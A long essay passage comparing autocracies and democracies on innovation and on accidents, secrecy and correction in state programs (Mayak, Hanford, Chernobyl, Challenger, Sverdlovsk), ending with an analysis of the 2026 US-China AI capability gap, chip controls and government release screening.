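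### Police contracts and Chinese AI companies

Knutsen expects dictators to hold back whatever threatens their power, but some new technology strengthens that power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied China's use of facial recognition, which helps the police identify protesters. They searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. They matched these purchases with news reports of local unrest and with the government register where Chinese companies must record new software.

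Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. Unrest might be more common where technology companies happen to be thriving, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest but has no obvious connection with a software company's plans. The results were similar.

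They called a contract politically motivated if a police or other security agency signed it in an area where unrest in the previous quarter had been above the median for all areas. To measure the effect on innovation, they used an event study, which tracks each company before and after its first such contract and compares it with companies that had none at the time. Two years after the contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Before they got their contracts, the winners had not been increasing their software output faster than the other companies.

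The likely reason is that police contracts give companies facial data that few could collect themselves. One contract in Heilongjiang Province called for a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people. A company that trains its software on police data can use what it learns in a product for shops.

The contracts also tripled the likelihood that a company would start to export. The increase was 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, compared with companies whose first contract came from another kind of public body, such as a hospital, in an area with similar levels of unrest. Exports are a useful check because foreign buyers need not follow the Chinese government's preferences. But the data include only 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies, so the estimate is rough.

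Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of the new products were small inventions, not breakthroughs. They found no sign that the contracts harmed other facial recognition companies, but they could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI or from other sciences. One of their checks also weakens the result. When they compared police contracts with other government contracts and adjusted for company size and contract value, the advantage of police contracts fell from about 10 products to about 4, and in one version it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They argue that a contract's value is part of how it helps a company, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

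The study does not compare China with a democracy, so it shows that an autocracy's purchases can help companies innovate, but not that they help more than a democracy's would. Beraja and colleagues mention American military research funding as a similar case. Police contracts signed in calmer areas also raised companies' output of commercial software, by about as much as those in areas with more unrest or slightly less. Money and data therefore seem to have mattered more than the political motive.

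The data also predate today's general-purpose AI models, since the last contracts in the study date from 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Facial recognition is a narrow task for which a police state has unusually good data. Developers train general-purpose models largely on text, images and code from the internet, so police video is much less of an advantage and censorship may be a handicap.

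### State money in Chinese companies

Studies of whether private or state-owned companies in China get more from their research spending conflict almost as much as studies of democracy and innovation. *Private Chinese Firms Innovate More Efficiently Than State-Owned Firms* (2017), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites figures compiled by Shang-Jin Wei, Zhuan Xie and Xiaobo Zhang. Private companies produced 0.5 patents for every million yuan they spent on research, and state-owned companies 0.2, even though the state companies received up to four times as much in research subsidies relative to their sales. In other data on Chinese companies, state companies get more patents from the same money, especially those owned by the central government. The central government's companies may be better than those owned by local governments. They may also be under more pressure to file patents, which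 would increase the number of patents but not their value.

A 2025 study of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2010 and 2022 found that companies with softer budget constraints innovated more, partly because their executives took more risks and were more overconfident. This can be partly reconciled with Qian and Xu's model, in which a funder's inability to stop paying is a handicap. Executives who expect a rescue will try more projects, and some of these will produce patents. Qian and Xu were concerned with the cost of projects that should have ended sooner, which patent counts don't measure. The sample also excludes most hopeless ventures, because they never reach the stock market.

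Evidence from Chinese cities fits the theory better. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* examines a reform of the national Budget Law that left local governments with less room to spend. Many switched from handing out subsidies to buying stakes in young companies. To isolate the reform's effect, the study compares cities that had relied heavily on subsidies with cities that had not. The reform led to fewer new companies, but the quality of those companies and their innovations rose, and private investors put in more money. These results are consistent with Sah and Stiglitz's argument that stricter screening lets fewer projects through and raises their average quality.

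### From national averages to a single program

A country's patents come from thousands of companies and laboratories that nobody coordinates, whereas a state-directed program has one goal and can take the best people and materials from everyone else. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, when it was far behind the United States in most civilian technology and a regression on national innovation would have predicted little chance of success.

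Even if the averages did apply to a single program, the effect might be modest. Suppose democracy sped up a program by the same percentage as it raised patents in Seo and Lee's fixed-effects estimates. A program that would take an autocracy ten years would take a democracy about seven months less with a 6% speedup and a little over two years less with a 28% speedup. Two years could decide a race, but programs under the same type of regime often differ by that much. Britain and Israel, both democracies, took 6 and 15 years to build an atomic bomb.

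Averages can also mislead about rare successes. The search for AGI depends on a few advances that may never recur, while most patents protect small improvements. Studies that count citations come closer to measuring importance, but Gao and colleagues found no effect on citations, and Audretsch and colleagues found an effect that could be small or large. Sah argues that centralized states have more extreme results, both good and bad, but these regressions were not designed to estimate the spread of results around the average.

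Research on centralization within one government bears more directly on state-directed programs. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) examined how China's central and local governments make policy. The data came from 3.7 million policy documents issued between 2004 and 2020, according to VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy*. Industrial policies imposed from the top tended to suit local conditions poorly and did less to make industries grow. Leaving policy to local officials also caused problems, because rivalry among them distorted which policies spread. Overall, Luo and colleagues estimate that the economic costs of centralizing clearly outweighed the benefits. China was a one-party state throughout, so this effect came from how the government was organized rather than from regime type. The study also concerns policies meant to suit many different places, and centralizing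 a program with a single laboratory and a single goal would sacrifice less local knowledge.

None of these studies measures how much danger a country accepted in order to innovate. Patent records, for example, don't show whether a reactor prototype poisoned its operators.

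## Accidents, secrecy and correction in state programs

Accidents are the best surviving evidence of how much danger a program accepted. How often they happened is a separate question from how soon someone admitted them and fixed the cause, although slow correction also leads to more accidents. If a fault has a 10% chance of causing an accident each year, the expected number of accidents is 0.2 if engineers remove it after two years and three if they leave it for thirty.

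One explanation for the Soviet Union's disasters is that autocracy makes programs dangerous, because officials are afraid to report problems and victims cannot complain. A rival explanation is that the disasters came from military urgency and secrecy, which could do the same harm under any government. Autocracies and democracies both ran secret programs as well as more open ones, so comparing their records provides a rough test of the two explanations. The table includes only deaths within months of an accident, not later deaths from cancer.

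| Accident | Deaths | Immediate cause | When the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak waste tank, Soviet Union, 1957 | Unknown | Cooling failed and the waste exploded | 1989 | More than 10,000 people had to move |
| Windscale reactor fire, Britain, 1957 | None | Fuel overheated and caught fire | Within days, but the full report in 1988 | Both reactors closed for good |
| Baikonur missile explosion, Soviet Union, 1960 | About 75–125 | An engine fired during repairs | 1989 | Stricter launch rules |
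| Apollo 1, US, 1967 | 3 | Fire in a cabin full of pure oxygen | Same day, full report after ten weeks | New hatch, less flammable cabin |
| Soyuz 1, Soviet Union, 1967 | 1 | Parachute failed | Same day, but not the earlier test failures | Redesigned parachute |
| Soyuz 11, Soviet Union, 1971 | 3 | A valve let the air out | Same day, but the cause in 1973 | Pressure suits for crews |
| Three Mile Island, US, 1979 | None | A valve stuck open and operators misread the signs | Within hours, full report after seven months | Better training and control rooms |
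| Sverdlovsk anthrax release, Soviet Union, 1979 | At least 66 | Missing air filter | 1992 | The weapons program continued |
| Challenger, US, 1986 | 7 | A booster seal failed in the cold | At once, full report after four months | Redesigned booster joint |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 | Power surge in a reactor with flawed control rods | After two and a half days, but the full design flaws in 1991 | Redesigned control rods |
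| Columbia, US, 2003 | 7 | Loose foam damaged a wing | Same day, full report after seven months | Inspections in orbit |

### Two towns that made plutonium

Mayak, in the southern Urals, made plutonium for Soviet bombs, and Hanford, in Washington State, made it for American ones. In a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, *Plutopia*, the historian Kate Brown estimates that each plant released about 350 million curies of radioactivity over four decades. Accidents caused only a small part of this. Brown calls the plants "disasters by design" because workers routinely put waste into rivers, trenches and the air.

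Her totals are rough, and her 2013 book put the figure at more than 200 million curies for each plant. They are also a poor measure of harm, since waste in a trench endangers fewer people than waste in drinking water. Mayak clearly did more harm. When it ran short of storage tanks, its managers dumped 3.2 million curies of highly radioactive waste into the small Techa River over about three years, without telling the villagers who drank from it. Hanford released up to 19,000 curies a day into the Columbia, a much larger and faster river.

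Mayak's workers also received substantially larger cumulative radiation doses than Hanford's, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that their average external dose was around 200 milligrays a year or higher until 1953, about ten times what international guidelines now allow.

Life in the towns that served Mayak and Hanford was much more alike. Soviet planners copied the idea of a closed city from Los Alamos and gave Mayak's staff good housing, schools and pay. Hanford's town, Richland, had no elections and no private property, because the federal government owned it and a contractor ran it. Managers at both plants took regular employees off the most contaminated jobs once their radiation doses rose too high. At Mayak they gave those jobs to prisoners and soldiers, and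 at Hanford to soldiers and migrant workers, many from minorities. Most of these people soon left, so later health studies missed them.

Brown found one whistleblower at Mayak in four decades, a KGB officer, and none at Hanford before the 1980s. Residents had reasons besides fear to keep quiet. According to the Wilson Center, the people of Mayak's town voted to keep their fences and guards even after the Soviet Union collapsed.

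Soviet doctors examined the Techa villagers every year and followed their families for four generations. They could study the effects of radiation freely because officials controlled who saw the results. In the United States, a former head of the National Cancer Institute told Brown that scientists had avoided the question because asking it "would be to go political". The Soviet state therefore knew more about its victims than the American government did, but the villagers benefited little from that knowledge.

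Hanford's neighbors learned about its releases in 1986, after local activists and reporters pressed the Energy Department to publish 19,000 pages of records. The records described a December 1949 experiment, kept secret for 36 years, in which the plant deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine. The Soviet government took 32 years to admit the 1957 explosion at Mayak. The CIA had known about the explosion since about 1960 but had not told the public either.

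Britain was in a similar hurry in 1957 to build a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could stop it, and managers at Windscale, its plutonium plant, pushed the reactors beyond their original purpose. When one caught fire that October, officials banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the investigators' full report because he feared it would discourage the United States from sharing nuclear secrets.

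### Rockets and their crews

The Baikonur explosion was probably the deadliest accident in the history of rocketry. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted a new missile to fly before the anniversary of the Revolution in November 1960. He had technicians repair it while it was full of fuel, and sat beside it to hurry them. After the explosion killed him, Soviet newspapers reported that he had died in a plane crash. In August 1965, a fire in an American missile silo in Arkansas killed 53 workers, a death toll of the same order, and Americans read about it the next day.

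The American space shuttle and the Soyuz have had similar rates of fatal flights. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights killed their crews, as did two of more than 150 crewed Soyuz flights, though many of the safe Soyuz flights took place after the Soviet Union ended. Engineers in both countries also fixed the causes at a similar speed. The Soviet program flew its next crew 18 months after Soyuz 1 and 27 months after Soyuz 11, while the American program took 21 months after Apollo 1, 32 after Challenger and 29 after Columbia. Both governments needed crews to return alive, and neither could hide a death on a flight it had announced.

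Soviet secrecy may have done more harm outside the program. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet press revealed it only in 1986. Some writers think earlier disclosure could have saved the Apollo 1 crew, although American engineers had seen oxygen fires in their own test chambers and still filled the cabin with pure oxygen.

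### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The Soviet Union launched a cosmonaut on Soyuz 1 after all three uncrewed test flights had gone badly wrong. Democracies can be reckless too, and NASA overrode a warning before the Challenger launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching below 53°F because the cold might affect the rubber seals. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

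The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because she thought managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She explains in *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) that the records changed her mind, because the actions that looked like violations were consistent with NASA's rules. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights. Each time, engineers studied the damage, made a repair and saw the shuttle return safely, until everyone working on the problem regarded it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On the night before the launch, the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade managers that the cold made it unsafe to fly.

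The Challenger case differs from the dictator's information problem, in which subordinates hide bad news out of fear. The engineers spoke up and managers heard them, but free speech doesn't determine how much proof an engineer must provide. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, adds that knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organization and that people explained away unwelcome test results.

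NASA replaced the faulty joint in less than three years but kept its habit of flying with known problems. Foam had struck the shuttle on many flights before it destroyed Columbia in 2003. "I can't believe we did this again," an employee told Vaughan when she later attended a NASA lunch.

### Reactors with known faults

Engineers had also known about the faults behind the worst American and Soviet reactor accidents. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a power station in Ohio, much as one did at Three Mile Island in March 1979. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. In 1983 tests at a Soviet reactor in Lithuania revealed that control rods meant to shut it down could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not know about this fault, although the designers did.

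The Chernobyl accident was far worse than the one at Three Mile Island, partly because only Three Mile Island had a strong containment building. American regulators required such buildings, but Britain's early nuclear power stations had none, so the contrast is not simply between democracy and dictatorship.

The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. In August 1986, Soviet officials told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were mainly to blame. Engineers modified the other reactors of the same type over the next few years, before the government published a full account of the design flaws.

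Records show that reports of health problems had reached the ministries. Brown told the Carnegie Council that she found whole collections of health records on the disaster. Local doctors had reported contaminated food and, increasingly from 1988, illness. She also criticizes a World Health Organization team of three scientists who toured the area for five days and found no health problems from radiation. Many radiation scientists dispute how much illness she attributes to the accident.

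### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States, and several American scientists thought it plausible.

Some of those scientists later disproved it in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the scientists used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews and a list of families who had received compensation to work out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from a military laboratory to the city's southern edge. Sheep and cows had died farther along the same line. In the days before people fell ill,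 the wind had blown in that direction only on Monday, April 2.

A former senior official of the weapons program told PBS Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. City officials vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible, but the military had not told even local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that those authorities might have saved more lives if they had known.

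Concealment has left the number of deaths uncertain. Meselson and colleagues documented 66, while *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses' estimate of about 105. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Later governments went back on this admission, and in 2012 Russia's official position was that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive biological weapons program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

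### Secrecy in two biological weapons programs

The United States and the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover.

Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that compares how the Soviet Union and the United States organized their weapons programs. In the Soviet program, secrecy raised costs and made the science worse. Rigid planning and political interference taught staff to follow the correct procedure, and some faked their results. The American program was open enough to be debated, though it kept much of its work secret. It lacked unified management, was repeatedly reorganized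 and seldom ranked high among the military's priorities. After almost three decades, it had not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces.

In his review of the book, Hymans asked how the Soviet program achieved anything if its organization was so bad. He suggested that its size and fragmentation gave scientists some protection from Moscow, whereas scientists in Iraq's small program had no such protection from Saddam. If he is right, dividing a program into compartments can shield competent people as well as keep them from sharing what they know. He also complained that the book never defines success, which makes the two programs hard to rank.

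The two governments differed more clearly in whether outsiders could stop the work. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army site in Utah after a nerve gas test, and the scandal helped turn opinion against chemical and biological weapons. President Nixon ended the offensive biological program in November 1969. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* also emphasizes protests at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The deaths at Sverdlovsk could not lead to a similar debate because the Soviet government denied that its program existed. But American openness had limits, since San Francisco's residents learned only in 1976 that the military had sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over their city in 1950.

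### American nuclear near misses

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of safety against the history of American nuclear forces. High-reliability theory holds that training, backups and a strong safety culture can make even hazardous operations nearly free of accidents. Normal accident theory holds that complex systems with closely linked parts will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found more support for normal accident theory. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard in Minnesota fired at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear. The alarm he raised set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons.

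Sagan's *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, describes a 1980 accident near Damascus, Arkansas. A repairman dropped a metal socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced a Titan II missile. The fuel later exploded and threw a nine-megaton warhead 200 yards from the silo. The warhead did not detonate, but the explosion fatally injured a mechanic, whom the Air Force then blamed. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, eventually persuaded the Pentagon to install safer devices in its warheads. Air Force officials had often opposed the devices because they feared the weapons would be less ready for use.

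Extra checks can also make people careless. In 2007 a bomber flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, because everyone assumed someone else had checked them.

Milan, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes Sagan's judgment that the American military performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". Sagan's evidence is strong against the idea that elections and a free press make a secret military program safe. But he did not have comparable Soviet records, so his evidence cannot establish that American and Soviet accident rates were equal.

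### How concealment changes the count

The number of accidents that outsiders know about depends on disclosure as well as danger:

known accidents = actual accidents × share disclosed

If an autocracy has 30 accidents and discloses 40% of them, and a democracy has 15 and discloses 80%, each appears to have had 12.

One example is criticality accidents, which happen when too much uranium or plutonium collects in one place and starts an uncontrolled chain reaction. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists 22 at plants that process these materials: 13 in Russia, seven in the United States and one each in Britain and Japan. An American laboratory published the first edition in 1967, but Russian experts did not help add their country's cases until the 2000 edition. The 1989 edition described American and British plant accidents but none of the twelve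 that had happened in the Soviet Union by then. A reader in 1989 would have concluded that American plants were more dangerous, although the Soviet Union had had more accidents.

The same review lists 38 accidents in reactors and experiments, 26 of them American and six Soviet or Russian. But it doesn't report how many experiments each country ran or how much material each handled, so neither set of figures gives an accident rate.

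The dates are more informative because they show that both countries became much safer at about the same time. Eleven of the 13 Russian plant accidents happened by 1968, and six of the seven American ones by 1964. The NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) notes that in the early years plants restarted after little investigation, whereas accidents since the mid-1970s have led to long shutdowns.

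Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data*, compared official COVID-19 death counts in up to 175 countries with estimates based on excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. Democracies reported far more deaths, mostly because autocracies underreported theirs. The estimates showed no clear overall difference between regimes, but among countries with high state capacity, democracies had fewer deaths. High-capacity democracies also gave the most accurate counts, which makes sense because a government must be both able to count deaths and willing to publish the total.

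Research on natural disasters also finds differences within regime types. Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011), in *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, found that earthquakes kill more people where governments have less incentive to protect the public, including in young democracies and in autocracies with weakly organized ruling parties. PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* estimates that average flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand's democracy, institutions and peace. These studies measure protection against known natural hazards, which differs from managing a new technology in secret.

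Outsiders know about many Soviet accidents partly because the Soviet Union collapsed. China's government is still in power, and its archives remain largely closed. When a Chinese rocket crashed near a village in February 1996, officials reported six deaths. Foreign observers suspected many more but have never been able to verify the toll.

### Does regime type affect accidents or their correction?

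Regime type has a clearer effect on correction than on the rate of accidents. The Soviet Union had more accidents at plutonium plants than the United States and exposed workers to higher radiation doses, but it was also poorer and in a hurry to catch up. In crewed spaceflight, where the counts are reliable, the two countries had similar accident rates.

In military programs, the Soviet government hid the events at Mayak for 32 years, Baikonur for 29 and Sverdlovsk for 13. The American government hid the Hanford experiment for 36 years and the San Francisco spraying for 26. This sample is tiny and hand-picked, but it gives no sign that democracies reveal military secrets sooner. In civilian programs, Americans learned much sooner than Soviet citizens what had gone wrong. They usually had a full public report within months, while Soviet citizens waited two years for the cause of the Soyuz 11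 deaths and five for a full account of Chernobyl's design.

Whether a program corrects a danger also depends on who is exposed to it. Mayak's managers eventually cut their workers' average external dose from around 200 milligrays a year to no more than 5, without any public pressure, because the plant needed trained staff. They had no such reason to protect the villagers on the Techa River. People like those villagers depend on reporters, courts and elected representatives, which Hanford's neighbors had and could use once the records became public.

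## American and Chinese AI in 2026: the lead, state direction and safety rules

At the end of 2026 the most capable public AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the start of 2026, while Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it.

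Nobody has reached AGI, so researchers cannot yet measure how long AI programs take from decision to result, as they have for the atomic bomb programs. But outsiders can test most AI products, which they could never do with Soviet reactors or Moon rockets.

### How many months behind?

A Chinese model's lag is the number of months since an American model first performed as well. The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measures this lag with its own tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured it for hacking skills. Both have studied GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI tracks how far the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, trail closed models, which users can access only through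 the developer.

| Model | Ability tested | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | UK AISI | 4–7 months |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Overall | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |

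The lag in hacking has shrunk, since UK AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But a lag in months depends on how fast the leader is moving as well as on the distance between the two:

lag in months = 12 × gap in index points ÷ points the frontier gains in a year

In points, China had gained very little by early 2026, and much of the apparent catching up came from faster American progress. The best Chinese models were about 9 points behind at the end of 2025, and the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a pace at which 8 points would take about seven months to cover. The record rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026, and at that pace 8 points would take less than five months.

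The gap looks even smaller in percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Small percentages can hide large differences near the top of a test. If one model solves 97% of the tasks and another solves 94%, the second fails twice as often.

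The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the choice of tests. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results from 35 benchmarks. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It compared less well in government tests, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Another test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

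A new release can also change the gap between American and Chinese models within weeks. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That put it two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). A comparison made only in late October would have suggested that the two countries were nearly even. By December 4, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

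All these figures describe public models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have far better models in-house. Axios reported in November 2026 that both American companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. The American lead is therefore probably longer than these figures suggest, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

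### Chips, copying and money

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in early 2025, and China about 15%. Their data covered only a minority of existing machines, and Chinese owners disclose less. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected an even wider gap in new chips, with Huawei producing about 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. McGuire supports US chip export controls, but a forecast several times higher would still leave a wide gap.

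The American export controls in force since October 2022 caused part of that gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to a belief among officials that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip ban and had never been money.

Washington has since become less sure of the policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to do without them. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers a stronger chip than the earlier rules allowed. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 reportedly runs on Huawei processors, a sign that China is learning to do without American chips anyway (*Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Poses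 Challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

It is hard to say how much of China's lag comes from the chip shortage. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 120 times as much computing power as training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored only 2 points lower. Public estimates for closed models can be badly wrong. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that those for Claude had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent progress. But the experiments that lead to better algorithms also require computing power, and a company catching up needs fewer of them.

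Chinese developers have also gained from distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's answers. American companies accuse them of relying on it, and some observers took a two-month lull in major Chinese releases last autumn as proof, because it followed new American defenses against copying. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved despite those defenses, and that the technical innovations Moonshot credits for Kimi K3 cannot be distilled. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped Moonshot but was nowhere near the whole explanation. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it means China's lag would probably be longer without American models to learn from.

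A simple comparison of regimes would attribute some of the effect of export controls to autocracy, as it would with the sanctions on Iraq's and Libya's bomb programs. France is a better comparison for China because it is a democracy with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 France's Mistral, among Europe's leading AI companies, released a model that scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored that January. Democracy and access to chips did not put France ahead of China. One of America's advantages over both is private investment, which Stanford put at $285.9 billion in 2025. By the spring of 2026, Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

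### Private companies do the frontier work in both countries

The leading Chinese models come from companies, as the American ones do. Z.ai's shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. The company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and was worth about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2. A hedge fund started DeepSeek. In its 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI noted the growing number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, both countries have a polyarchy, in which one laboratory may take up an idea that another rejects.

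"Private" has a looser meaning in China. State funds from cities such as Hangzhou and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in 2025, and the party can put pressure on any company. Still, Beijing did not choose these companies' designs or set their release dates, whereas Stalin's government made such decisions for the Soviet bomb.

### Washington's hand

The American program that most resembles a state-directed effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where AI could speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. Two dozen organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to take part. The mission aims to use AI in science rather than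 to build AGI. The department's first investments, just over $320 million, equaled about 0.1 percent of private American spending on AI that year.

The government has had more effect by controlling releases. In June 2026 another executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before the public. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now licenses AI models in practice.

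Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5. On Code Arena, where programmers vote for the better code without knowing which model wrote it, GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5. Since nobody could use Fable 5, GLM-5.2 was the highest-ranked model available (China AI Dispatch, 2026). An extra required approval will sometimes hold back a good project, and in this case it held back Fable 5 for 19 days.

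Outsiders also can't judge how well an extra screener works unless it explains its methods. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Congress, courts and newspapers can press for the details, but for now the American government is screening AI largely in secret.

Anthropic could not refuse the June order, so the US government can evidently stop a leading AI company. But the government did not gain control of what Anthropic builds, or of its staff and computers, which a nationalized effort would require.

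### Beijing's hand

China announced plans in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its plans since then have mostly been about using the technology. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and never mentions AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state effort to build AGI would need to.

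Transformer's article sets out to show that American companies exaggerate the race with China, and published plans are weak evidence about secret ones. The Special Competitive Studies Project's count of at least two national AGI programs suggests otherwise, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. State laboratories such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence are pursuing AGI, but the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it and thinks AGI will need to interact with the physical world. None of the Chinese models that CAISI tested came from that institute. If language models don't lead to AGI, China will have a publicly funded alternative that few American investors would have paid for.

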